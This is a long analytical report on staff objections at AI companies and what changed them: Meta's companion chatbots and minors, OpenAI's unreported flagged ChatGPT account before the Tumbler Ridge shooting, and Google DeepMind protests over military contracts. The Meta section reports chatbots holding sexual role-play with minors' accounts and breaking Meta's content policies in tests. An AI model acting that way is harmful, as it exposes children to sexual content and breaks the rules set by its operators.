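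The documents Reuters described include nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself, only colleagues' reports of his views. The leaders of the AI group may have invoked his name to end an argument. He may also have postponed parental controls and the employee heard this as a refusal. But the safety staff had made a specific request, senior people had considered it, and Meta released the companions without the controls. This is stronger evidence that private pressure failed than there is for OpenAI's exit agreements, where the known objections came from individuals negotiating their own departures.

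Meta staff apparently won the argument over underage characters, and Zuckerberg reportedly said that adults should not be able to use them for romance. More than a year later, in 2025, the Journal still found sexualised underage characters among the chatbots. Either Meta never turned his instruction into a working safeguard, or the safeguard was easy to get around.

### How the messages became public

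Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, a procedure called discovery. The public usually sees these documents only if a party quotes them in a filing or shows them in court. New Mexico obtained the messages through discovery and quoted them in a filing that became public on 26 January 2026. Documents from before the concerns became public are available only because a court could compel Meta to produce them.

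A court was in a position to do so partly by luck. New Mexico had sued Meta on 5 December 2023, before the companions came out and Sinha wrote his message. *Yes, Mark Zuckerberg's social media products are harmful for children* (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026) describes how the state's investigators had posed as children on social media and recorded the sexual solicitations they received. The suit was about adults preying on children through Facebook and Instagram. It was still open when the chatbots became controversial, and its subject was close enough for the state to ask about them. A company with no such lawsuit pending could have similar messages that no outsider will read.

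Discovery also made it possible to check what anonymous sources had told reporters. The Journal had learned of the internal concerns from people familiar with them. It also reported that Zuckerberg had wanted looser safeguards. Nusca (2025), in *Meta's AI chatbots were happy to make things sexual*, noted that the concerns reportedly came from staff in several departments. A spokesperson denied that Meta had overlooked protections for young people. Nine months later, the messages confirmed that senior staff had objected, and the meeting summary was consistent with the claim about Zuckerberg. The anonymous accounts that OpenAI refused to give its superalignment team more computing power have not been tested in a comparable way. The Meta case does not show that those accounts are accurate, but it is a reason not to dismiss them because the sources were unnamed.

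The state chose these court documents to win a case, so they are a selective record. The published messages mostly cover January to March 2024. They do not show what Meta's staff did over the following year, or what arguments the AI group's leaders made against parental controls. Messages on those points could make the company look better or worse.

### From the first report to the removal of teenagers

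After hearing about the staff's concerns, the Journal held hundreds of test conversations with the chatbots over several months. On 26 April 2025, it reported that the chatbots took part in sexual role-play with users of all ages, including on accounts registered to minors, and sometimes in celebrities' voices.

Meta called the testing manipulative and the scenarios "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", according to Startup Daily's *Meta's celebrity AI chatbots accused of sexting minor*. It said it had nevertheless taken "additional measures". The Journal found that accounts registered to minors could no longer engage in sexual role-play with Meta AI, the company's main chatbot. Meta made this change after the newspaper's inquiries but before the article ran.

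Politicians responded quickly. On 29 April, senators wrote to Zuckerberg that they were "appalled" and that Meta had gone ahead "despite repeated warnings and apparent internal concerns" (U.S. Senate, 2025). State attorneys general cited the Journal's article in a letter of 27 May (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). ParentsTogether Action, a children's advocacy group, had issued its own warning in April after its testers, posing as a 14-year-old, found a chatbot that encouraged a relationship with an adult.

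In August, Reuters reported on an internal Meta rulebook called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies classed "romantic or sensual" conversation with a child as acceptable. One example concerned an eight-year-old. Meta deleted these passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone said they "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", while a company representative told Engadget that the passages were hypothetical examples, not policy.

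Neither explanation fits well with the messages of March 2024, in which employees described romantic chatbots for users under 18 as work in progress. Someone may have written the example about a young child by mistake, but romance for teenagers looks like a product decision. The rulebook also shows how narrow the April change was. Meta stopped sexual role-play on minors' accounts but for almost four months kept written rules that allowed romantic conversation with minors.

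Senators wrote to Zuckerberg again to ask for an end to targeted advertising to minors, a system for referring users to mental health services and more research into how chatbots affect children, Semafor reported. Later in August, Meta introduced interim limits on what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers. On 8 September, Senator Edward Markey (2025) urged the company to bar minors from its chatbots. He had first asked for this in 2023, before the companions existed, and now told Zuckerberg, "You disregarded that request".

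Meta announced in October that it was building parental controls for its AI characters, about 19 months after an employee said Zuckerberg had refused them. In the week before the filing of 26 January 2026, it stopped teenagers from using the characters. A Meta representative quoted in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* said the company was "pausing teen access to AI characters completely until the updated version is ready" so that it could deliver the promised controls.

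| Date | What came just before | What Meta changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Questions from the Journal about its test conversations | Ended sexual role-play on accounts registered to minors |
| August 2025 | Questions from Reuters about the rulebook | Deleted the passages on romantic conversation with children |
| Later in August 2025 | The Reuters report and the reaction in Congress | Set interim limits on conversations with teenagers |
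| October 2025 | Markey's letter and growing attention from regulators | Announced parental controls |
| January 2026 | The approach of the New Mexico trial, due to start on 2 February | Removed teenagers' access until a new version is ready |

### Publicity, the lawsuit or the regulators?

The first two changes have the clearest cause. In April, Meta presented its new measures as a response to people who might repeat the Journal's tests, and in August it deleted the passages after Reuters asked about them. No court or regulator had ordered either step. Both changes came before the articles were published, so the company was responding to the prospect of publicity. Meta's staff had raised closely related objections more than a year earlier, so the danger was not new to the company, though the reporters may have given it new information about how the chatbots behaved in practice.

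By October, senators and attorneys general were also demanding action. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had opened an inquiry in September into companion chatbots at several companies, including Meta. In November, Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) described a new bipartisan bill to ban AI companions for minors. By then, companies were adjusting their child safety policies, including parental controls, so Meta was acting along with much of the industry.

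Publicity gave officials something to act on. The senators wrote three days after the Journal's article and took their facts from it, and the attorneys general cited it in their first footnote. The officials' demands then made it harder for Meta to wait for the story to fade. Officials might eventually have reached the subject without the press reports, but Markey's first letter, sent before there was evidence of harm, achieved little.

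The New Mexico lawsuit is a stronger alternative explanation, because it began before any of these reports. It probably explains the timing of the January removal, since Meta faced a jury within about two weeks on claims that it had misled the public about children's safety. Meta had also handed over the staff messages, so its lawyers knew that the state could use them. Meta said it was waiting for the parental controls to be ready, which is compatible with this. But the controls alone do not explain why it acted that week, because it had announced them in October and left the characters open to teenagers for another three months.

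The filing became public after the removal, so publicity about it cannot have caused the removal. Headlines that placed the two events side by side could easily make readers think it did.

Press reports probably led to the restrictions of 2025, partly by alarming officials, and the coming trial probably hastened the full removal. If the matter had stayed private, Meta would probably have kept teenagers' access for longer, since its leaders had already heard the objections and gone ahead. But publicity worked slowly. The full removal came nine months after the Journal's article, with two major investigations in between, and each early concession went little further than what reporters had just found.

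### The tests and the verdict

At the trial, Damon McCoy, a New York University professor testifying as an expert witness, presented more internal evidence from tests in which Meta had checked a chatbot's behaviour against its own content policies. According to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, the company's chatbots broke the policies up to 67% of the time.

Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) describes tests of a chatbot that Meta had not released, so the percentage cannot show how often the companions teenagers were using broke the rules. Developers run such tests to find faults before release, and finding many in a product that was not released is partly a sign that the testing worked. The results do show that Meta could measure this kind of failure, and that keeping a chatbot within its policies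 was a hard technical problem as well as a question of what the policies should allow.

On 24 March 2026, the jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act and set a $375 million penalty. JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* quotes Torrez as saying that executives had "disregarded warnings from their own employees". Meta's lawyer, Kevin Huff, had told the jury that the company did not deceive anyone and had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (2026).

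The verdict concerned Meta's platforms broadly, not its chatbots. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) sets out how the jury reached its figure. Jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or would not have used them had they known. They counted 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, for a total of $375 million. The share of this penalty that reflects the companion chatbots, if any, cannot be determined. The total was less than 0.2% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

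### The judge's order

In May 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the later phase of the case without a jury to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone. On 6 August he ruled that it had and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people's mental health problems, and to follow a long list of safety requirements for five years. With the jury's penalty, Meta's liability came to $942 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *New Mexico Wins Historic Court Judgment Against Meta*. A ruling in a separate data-privacy suit ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

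Chatbots take up four of the judgment's 201 numbered paragraphs. Biedscheid said that Meta had spent much of the case explaining how teenagers get around its age checks, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use chatbots as intended. He found such misuse "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". He did not cite the 2024 messages, in which Meta's own staff had foreseen much of this misuse, although they would have supported his finding.

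He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. The rule for adults closely resembles what Sinha and Davis recommended two and a half years earlier.

The order applies in only one state, and ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) noted that Meta had no deadline to introduce the measures. The company said it would appeal, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. If Meta pays a bond, the five-year period pauses during the appeal, which Torrez told Source NM could take "months, if not years". The judge also found that Meta had made "significant improvements to adolescent protections" during the lawsuit. That supports the idea that litigation influenced the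 company, but he was describing its platforms generally and did not say why Meta made the improvements.

New Mexico had also asked for an independent child safety monitor, paid for by Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that the monitor could have investigated the company's internal systems, taken confidential reports from its employees and published findings regularly. Staff in the position of Sinha or Davis could then have told someone outside Meta when their recommendations failed. Biedscheid refused because he thought the state had been too vague about what the monitor would measure and by what standard. Instead, Meta must report on its own compliance twice a year. The judge may still appoint a monitor if disputes over a particular requirement keep returning to court.

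## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account

In June 2025, about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed what to do about a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. The company's automated systems had flagged the user's account. Some of the employees urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

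On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were two of the suspect's relatives, killed at home, and five students and a staff member at the local school. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) identified the account's owner, an 18-year-old who also died at the school, as the suspect. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after learning of the shooting. The public learned of the company's internal debate about ten days later, from The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026).

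### The rule in force in June 2025

OpenAI told the Journal that it reported users to the police only if their activity posed a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Under that standard, someone who wrote seriously about shooting people but gave no sign of when could be considered a credible risk but not an imminent one.

In a letter to the Canadian government, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that in June 2025 the company had not found "credible and imminent planning". She said it had since made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack with ChatGPT. The earlier criteria presumably gave those three details a lot of weight.

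OpenAI said it weighed the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause a person and their family. False alarms are a serious problem because very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. In an invented example, reviewers see 10,000 violent accounts a year, five of which belong to future attackers. A loose rule for reporting accounts to the police might catch four of the five but also wrongly pick out 2% of the rest, sending police to about 200 harmless people. A stricter rule might wrongly pick out only 0.1%, or about ten people, but catch just one attacker.

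OpenAI typically referred only 15 to 30 cases a year, according to *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, Inshorts' summary of the Journal's reporting. At one meeting, staff pushed for more referrals while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

Many users also objected to any reporting at all. In late August 2025, OpenAI mentioned in a long blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that it might refer threats against others to the police. Noor Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that people were "incensed". After the shooting, Michael Geist (2026), a professor at the University of Ottawa, warned that making chatbot companies responsible for reporting private conversations would encourage corporate surveillance. He saw no significant difference between monitoring chatbots and having Google monitor emails. Amber Mac, a technology commentator quoted in BetaKit's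 *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, rejected the comparison because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. Her objection is a good reason to hold a company responsible for its chatbot's replies, but it does not settle how many false alarms are acceptable.

### Who objected, and who decided

OpenAI has confirmed that it considered alerting the police and that human reviewers examined the account. The claim that some staff urged a referral originally came from the Journal's anonymous sources, which are the second-lowest grade of evidence.

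The Journal described a divided group of employees and a decision by the company's leaders, but later accounts departed from this in opposite directions. In a civil claim filed in British Columbia in March, the family of a badly injured girl alleged that approximately 12 employees had seen an imminent risk and recommended telling the police, Global News reported. By that account, everyone in the discussion wanted to tell the police. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), summarising the Journal in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, wrote that the dozen staff themselves "ultimately decided not to" alert the authorities. The Journal's version is the better guide unless the family has evidence of its own.

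Which leaders made the decision is also disputed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes new complaints that 30 people who had been at the school filed in California on 2 September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended a referral, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. One plaintiff alleges that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision, and that Sam Altman ratified it. She alleges this "on information and belief", meaning that she believes it but does not know it first-hand.

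Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer who had signed OpenAI's separation letters, replied that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that public relations played any role. He did not tell Bond who had made the decision. The available evidence does not show whether the lawyers prevailed, as the report of their argument for privacy might suggest, or the public relations team did. The staff may have lost a dispute about how to balance two legitimate concerns, or the company may have put its image first.

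### Pressure from Ottawa

By the evening of 20 February, OpenAI had confirmed that it banned the account without a referral (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). Three days later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company's safety team (Osman, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, 2026). OpenAI representatives met Solomon and three other ministers on 24 February, and the ministers were disappointed that the company had offered so little. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, told reporters that if changes were "not forthcoming very quickly, the government's going to be making changes", The Logic reported.

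OpenAI replied on 26 February with O'Leary's letter. She wrote that the company had already revised its criteria, and that if it came across the banned account now, it would report it to the police. She also made further promises:

- OpenAI would keep strengthening its referral criteria with the Canadian government and outside experts.
- It would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police.
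- It would direct users in distress to support services in their own country or region.
- It would get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems.

OpenAI made the last promise because it had just discovered that the suspect had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. The company had failed to detect the account until the suspect's name became public.

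British Columbia Premier David Eby called the commitments "cold comfort for the people of Tumbler Ridge", according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. He wanted a national minimum standard for reporting because he didn't trust companies to set their own.

On 4 March, Altman spoke to Solomon by video. BetaKit noted that Altman's commitments closely mirrored those in the letter, but Solomon said Altman had also agreed to apply the new criteria to cases OpenAI had already flagged and to report any that qualified to the RCMP. Solomon wanted this review to cover every message flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson did not confirm that the company would do the review.

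In late April, a local newspaper published a letter in which Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The apology did not change any rules, but on 28 April OpenAI published its more flexible criteria in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

### Lawsuits and proposed laws

The next day, families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in California, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had rejected the safety team's advice to notify the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). British Columbia filed its own suit there on 21 September, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

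It is uncertain whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. They had already visited the suspect's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. They would therefore have had good reason to take a warning seriously, but their earlier visits had not prevented the attack.

OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia. It later argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police because it was not like a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. The court papers became public on 7 December, several weeks after OpenAI filed them, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

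In the same filing, OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting the suspect's chats selectively. It said ChatGPT had refused the suspect's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Those figures suggest ChatGPT often responded cautiously. But unless most of the refusals came before the ban, the figures also make it harder to understand why OpenAI did not notice the second account.

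Outsiders may soon be able to judge the June decision better. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the quoted chats entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. The parties have not yet resolved how much of the complete logs to release.

Canada's politicians have been slower to change the law. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). On 29 September, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant a digital safety bill his government had already proposed or something new (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

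### When did OpenAI change its rule?

Press and government pressure cannot have caused the more flexible criteria if OpenAI adopted them before the shooting. O'Leary's letter suggests that it did, but gives no exact date. She wrote that "several months ago" the company had begun working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to refine its criteria, but she did not say exactly when the criteria changed. Elsewhere in the letter, she wrote that OpenAI had changed its referral protocol "over the past several months", a period that could include the two weeks after the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, and OpenAI did not answer.

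OpenAI's descriptions of the rule help to narrow the date and show what changed:

| Date of the rule or statement | Test for a referral | What OpenAI does if a case meets it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, as described later | Credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others | Refers the case to the police |
| Late August 2025 | "Imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "May refer" it |
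| 26 February 2026 | "Imminent and credible risk", even if the user does not discuss target, means and timing | Would refer the June 2025 account |
| 28 April 2026 | The same flexible test | "We notify law enforcement" |

Every version of the test required the danger to be imminent. OpenAI changed the evidence that reviewers needed to see, so that a user could meet the test without describing a plan. The August post doesn't mention this, but it was a brief public summary and may have left out details of the internal criteria. If O'Leary's account is accurate, OpenAI probably made the change in the second half of 2025, most likely in the autumn.

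BetaKit wrote, "After the incident, OpenAI said it tightened its protocols". Many readers would take this to mean that OpenAI made the change after the shooting, but it could also mean that OpenAI only announced the change then. Readers who assume the first meaning would attribute the new rule to the killings or the press, when it may already have been months old.

OpenAI had a motive to say it had acted early, just as it had when Kwon claimed his team had found the problem with the exit papers before Vox did. But this claim also embarrassed the company. If the new criteria were in force by the autumn, OpenAI failed to apply a rule that would have led it to report the suspect before the shooting, even though its staff had argued over the account only months earlier. A company inventing a favourable story would probably have avoided that admission, which makes the early date somewhat more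 believable.

### Separating the causes

If OpenAI revised the criteria in the autumn, the June debate may have been one reason. Staff had just disagreed over a case that the old test handled badly, and some wanted more referrals generally. Their private objection would then have helped to change the rule, though it failed to get this account reported. That would count against the strong form of the claim, but no published document connects the debate with the revision. OpenAI was also under scrutiny over ChatGPT's effects on users in mental distress, the subject of its August post, and may have consulted the experts for that reason. The outcry after the post is an unlikely cause, since those critics wanted fewer reports to the police.

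The causes of OpenAI's later promises are easier to separate. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would set up the police contacts "per the request of the Ministers", who had summoned the company after the Journal's report. Publicity therefore influenced OpenAI through the government, much as it had Meta. The ministers might have learned of the account without the report, because OpenAI had contacted the RCMP about the suspect, but probably not within two weeks of the shooting.

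The killings did more than the leak of the June debate to prompt OpenAI's promise to detect returning users. OpenAI discovered the second account because the suspect's name became public, and it would have had strong reason to fix its detection system even without the leak.

The review of old cases would be the best example of outside pressure getting OpenAI to do something it had not done on its own. By OpenAI's account, such a review in the autumn would have led it to report the suspect. But the only evidence that Altman agreed to the review is Solomon's statement, and the B.C. government (2026) later complained that OpenAI's commitments had "yet to be matched by meaningful action" for the people most affected.

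Dated copies of the referral protocol would show when the rule changed, and a count of referrals before and after would show whether the change mattered in practice. The plaintiffs could seek both through discovery if the California cases go ahead.

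## Google DeepMind staff and military contracts

Nearly 200 Google DeepMind staff signed an internal letter in May 2024 asking for an end to military use of the AI they build. The press revealed the letter three months later. Google did not do what they asked, either before or after the letter became public. It has since deleted its written pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks.

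### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Opponents of military work at Google still look back to 2018, when the company was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage as part of selecting targets. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, recounts that management resisted at first, while thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned. Google then chose not to renew the contract and was wary of defence work for some time afterwards.

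Staff pressure evidently worked in 2018, but it is harder to tell whether publicity was necessary, because open employee protest puts pressure on management from inside and outside the company at once.

After the revolt, Google published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause injury, or surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. As TIME pointed out, Google could still develop something potentially harmful if it concluded that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and the principles did not rule out selling AI to armed forces.

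DeepMind's staff could also point to an older promise that the lab's leaders obtained when Google bought it in 2014, that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. The leaders hoped an independent ethics board would govern its use, but the board met only once, and Google's general principles soon replaced it. The leaders tried to win more autonomy in 2021 and failed. In 2023 Google merged the lab with its other AI team, and DeepMind's technology became part of the cloud software that Google sells to governments.

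### The letter of 16 May 2024

A month before the letter, TIME had revealed that Google was supplying cloud computing and AI services directly to Israel's defence ministry. The contract came under Project Nimbus, a wider agreement with the Israeli government. The signers linked to that article and to reports that the Israeli military used AI for mass surveillance and for choosing bombing targets in Gaza. They named no particular military, and wrote that the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict". Their argument was that any involvement with armed forces or weapons makers conflicted with the AI Principles and harmed DeepMind's standing as a leader in responsible AI. They made three requests of DeepMind's leaders:

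- Investigate the allegations that militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud.
- Cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology.
- Set up a new governance body to keep military customers from using it in future.

The signers made up about 5% of DeepMind's staff, which implies a workforce of around 4,000. They wrote that they believed the lab's leadership shared their concerns.

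At a staff meeting in June, someone asked the executives to respond. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy legally bound its cloud customers. Neither point addressed the signers' concern about what customers did with the technology, whoever had designed it. Several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company could see little of how governments used its cloud, so it might not be able to tell whether a customer was breaking the policy.

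By August, Google had met none of the three requests, according to four people who spoke to TIME. "We have received no meaningful response from leadership," one said. Google told the magazine that it complied with its AI Principles. It said Nimbus was for government ministries using its commercial cloud, and was not "directed at" classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The signers had objected in May that Google did not deny the allegations in this standard reply.

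TIME's reporter read a copy of the letter and notes from the June meeting, so the private stage is better documented than in most cases. The claim that Google had met none of the requests comes from unnamed people, but staff were still asking for an ethics body two years later.

It is less clear whether the letter was a fair test of private pressure. Its signers made specific requests and waited three months, which is long enough to begin an investigation. But they wrote to DeepMind's leaders, and the contracts belonged to Google's cloud business. One DeepMind employee had told TIME in April that military work "isn't really our decision any more". The lab's leaders could have opened an inquiry or argued the signers' case to Google's management, but they probably could not have cancelled a government contract themselves.

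No concession is known to have followed the leak. Microsoft later withdrew some services from Israeli military intelligence, but Google stood by Nimbus. The leak may not have added much pressure, because TIME had already exposed the contract in April. In August, readers learned only that some DeepMind staff objected to it. Vox's reports on OpenAI, by comparison, had revealed contracts that almost nobody outside the company had seen.

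### The end of the weapons pledge

In February 2025, about six months after the leak, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from the AI Principles on its public website. The DeepMind signers had based their case on the principles. Anyone who complained after the change would have to argue that Google's work was wrong, not just that Google was breaking its word.

No published source connects the revision with the letter. Google more likely wanted to be free to compete for defence work. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later insisted that the principles "haven't changed", according to Alexander Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Turner also addresses the argument that Google should "work with Western democracies" to "beat China". He thinks the company could do that without giving in to every demand from the Trump administration.

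### The classified agreement of April 2026

In late April 2026, Google agreed that the Pentagon could use Gemini inside classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Under the agreement, Gemini is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said Google must also remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful.

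The word "lawful" covers more than it may appear to. Legal experts say the authorities can buy data about people from commercial brokers and have AI combine it into detailed profiles, even though several American laws seem to prohibit mass surveillance of citizens. A DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Nolan thought today's large language models were too big and slow to run inside a drone. He was more worried that such contracts would set a precedent for future systems and that the terms would be hard to tighten later.

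Turner had spent about two months trying to prevent the deal. In his account of resigning, he writes that he met Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, for lunch, and turned to the chief executive when nobody else responded. He also wrote a framework of red lines and oversight rules for government AI contracts, and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google would not cave, but the company never evaluated his framework and then quietly signed the deal. Kanchwala also writes in *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience* that Turner urged stronger restrictions for months before he left.

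This is a better test of private pressure than the 2024 letter, since Turner had a written proposal and approached people near the top of Google before it signed. But this is one participant's account, and others may have objected in ways he never saw. Dean, for example, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its own dispute with the Pentagon. It also seems quite likely that the Pentagon would have rejected Turner's framework even if Google had adopted it, an objection he anticipates. After Anthropic refused the "any lawful purpose" terms, the Pentagon ordered the armed forces and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. It also labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic challenged in court.

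Public pressure also began before Google signed. According to Nolan, nearly 600 employees signed an open letter of protest after the negotiations became public. Google went ahead and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so. By early May, the letter had around a thousand signatures, according to the anonymous researcher. In June, Collins (2026) reported in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* that a Google director was leaving over the Pentagon contracts, but the agreement stayed in place.

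Google says publicly that it remains committed to keeping its AI out of domestic mass surveillance and out of autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight, according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns*. Nolan noted that the company could also argue that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, and that refusing could have brought serious legal and business risks. The way Anthropic was treated makes the argument about risks hard to dismiss, even for someone who thinks Google should have refused.

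OpenAI's experience suggests that critics could still win concessions after a company had signed a contract. OpenAI said publicly that it supported Anthropic's red lines, then made its own Pentagon deal. Employees protested, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, which Google's lacked, but he warned that unpublished parts of the contract might undermine that guarantee.

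Google's terms were therefore probably weaker, but they caused less outcry. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, found this disappointing. The anonymous researcher suspected that Google was hoping people had moved on after the row over OpenAI. Publicity may have achieved so little at Google partly because there was less of it.

### Why staff have less leverage than in 2018

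Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, blames layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry. She said companies want to spend the money on AI and think it may even replace engineers. She added that tech workers had never organised well because employers used to treat them generously. She also thought Google had learned from Maven. It closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to find one another.

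The anonymous researcher said many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon deal or the letter opposing it, because Google never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed. The closest it came was an internal memo on "responsible AI" and military partnerships that did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement.

Some people at DeepMind believe staff have bargaining power. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites two employees who said that the lab cannot easily replace its researchers, that its human resources team worries about losing them, and that it has not laid anyone off in years. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October 2026, said companies could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain systems such as Gemini, though she did not think one was close. If they are right, the general decline in tech workers' bargaining power applies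 less to DeepMind than to the rest of Google.

Researchers can use that power only if enough of them act together, and the 2026 letter attracted far fewer signatures than the Maven petition. Google's employees could still organise in large numbers over other matters. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reported that in July union leaders delivered a petition for protection against layoffs, with 4,500 signatures, to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The loss of the mailing lists therefore cannot fully explain the drop. Either fewer employees objected to military work than in 2018, or fewer of them knew about it in time.

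Google also had more to lose by giving way than in 2018, when it could satisfy its staff by letting one contract lapse. In 2026 the Pentagon had just tried to drive one of Google's competitors out of the defence supply chain. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind researcher who said staff had never had very direct leverage, and that it had always worked by "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that the company gave up. Staff now had less power to put pressure on Google, even though changing its mind would take more pressure than before.

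### The union drive

On 5 May 2026, DeepMind employees in London asked management to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite as their representatives. They were seeking what would be the first union at a leading AI lab. Many of their demands developed those of the 2024 letter:

| Letter of May 2024 | Union campaign of 2026 | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology | End use of Google AI by the US and Israeli militaries | Agreed to classified use by the US military |
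| Uphold the AI Principles | Restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance | Removed the pledge in February 2025 |
| Create a governance body to prevent military use | Create an independent ethics oversight body | No known concession |
| No such request | Let individuals refuse work on moral grounds | Disputes that a union could negotiate over this |

The union polled only its own members at DeepMind, and 98% of those who voted backed the request for recognition. Union members usually want their employer to recognise the union, so this figure is a poor guide to opinion across the office. Headlines saying that the workers had voted to unionise were therefore misleading. Google pointed out that its employees as a whole had not voted.

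On 20 May, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public mediation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). A formal ballot of about 1,200 London staff had not yet taken place when Steinhorn wrote on 1 December. The union will win if more people vote for it than against, and the organisers hope over half the office will take part.

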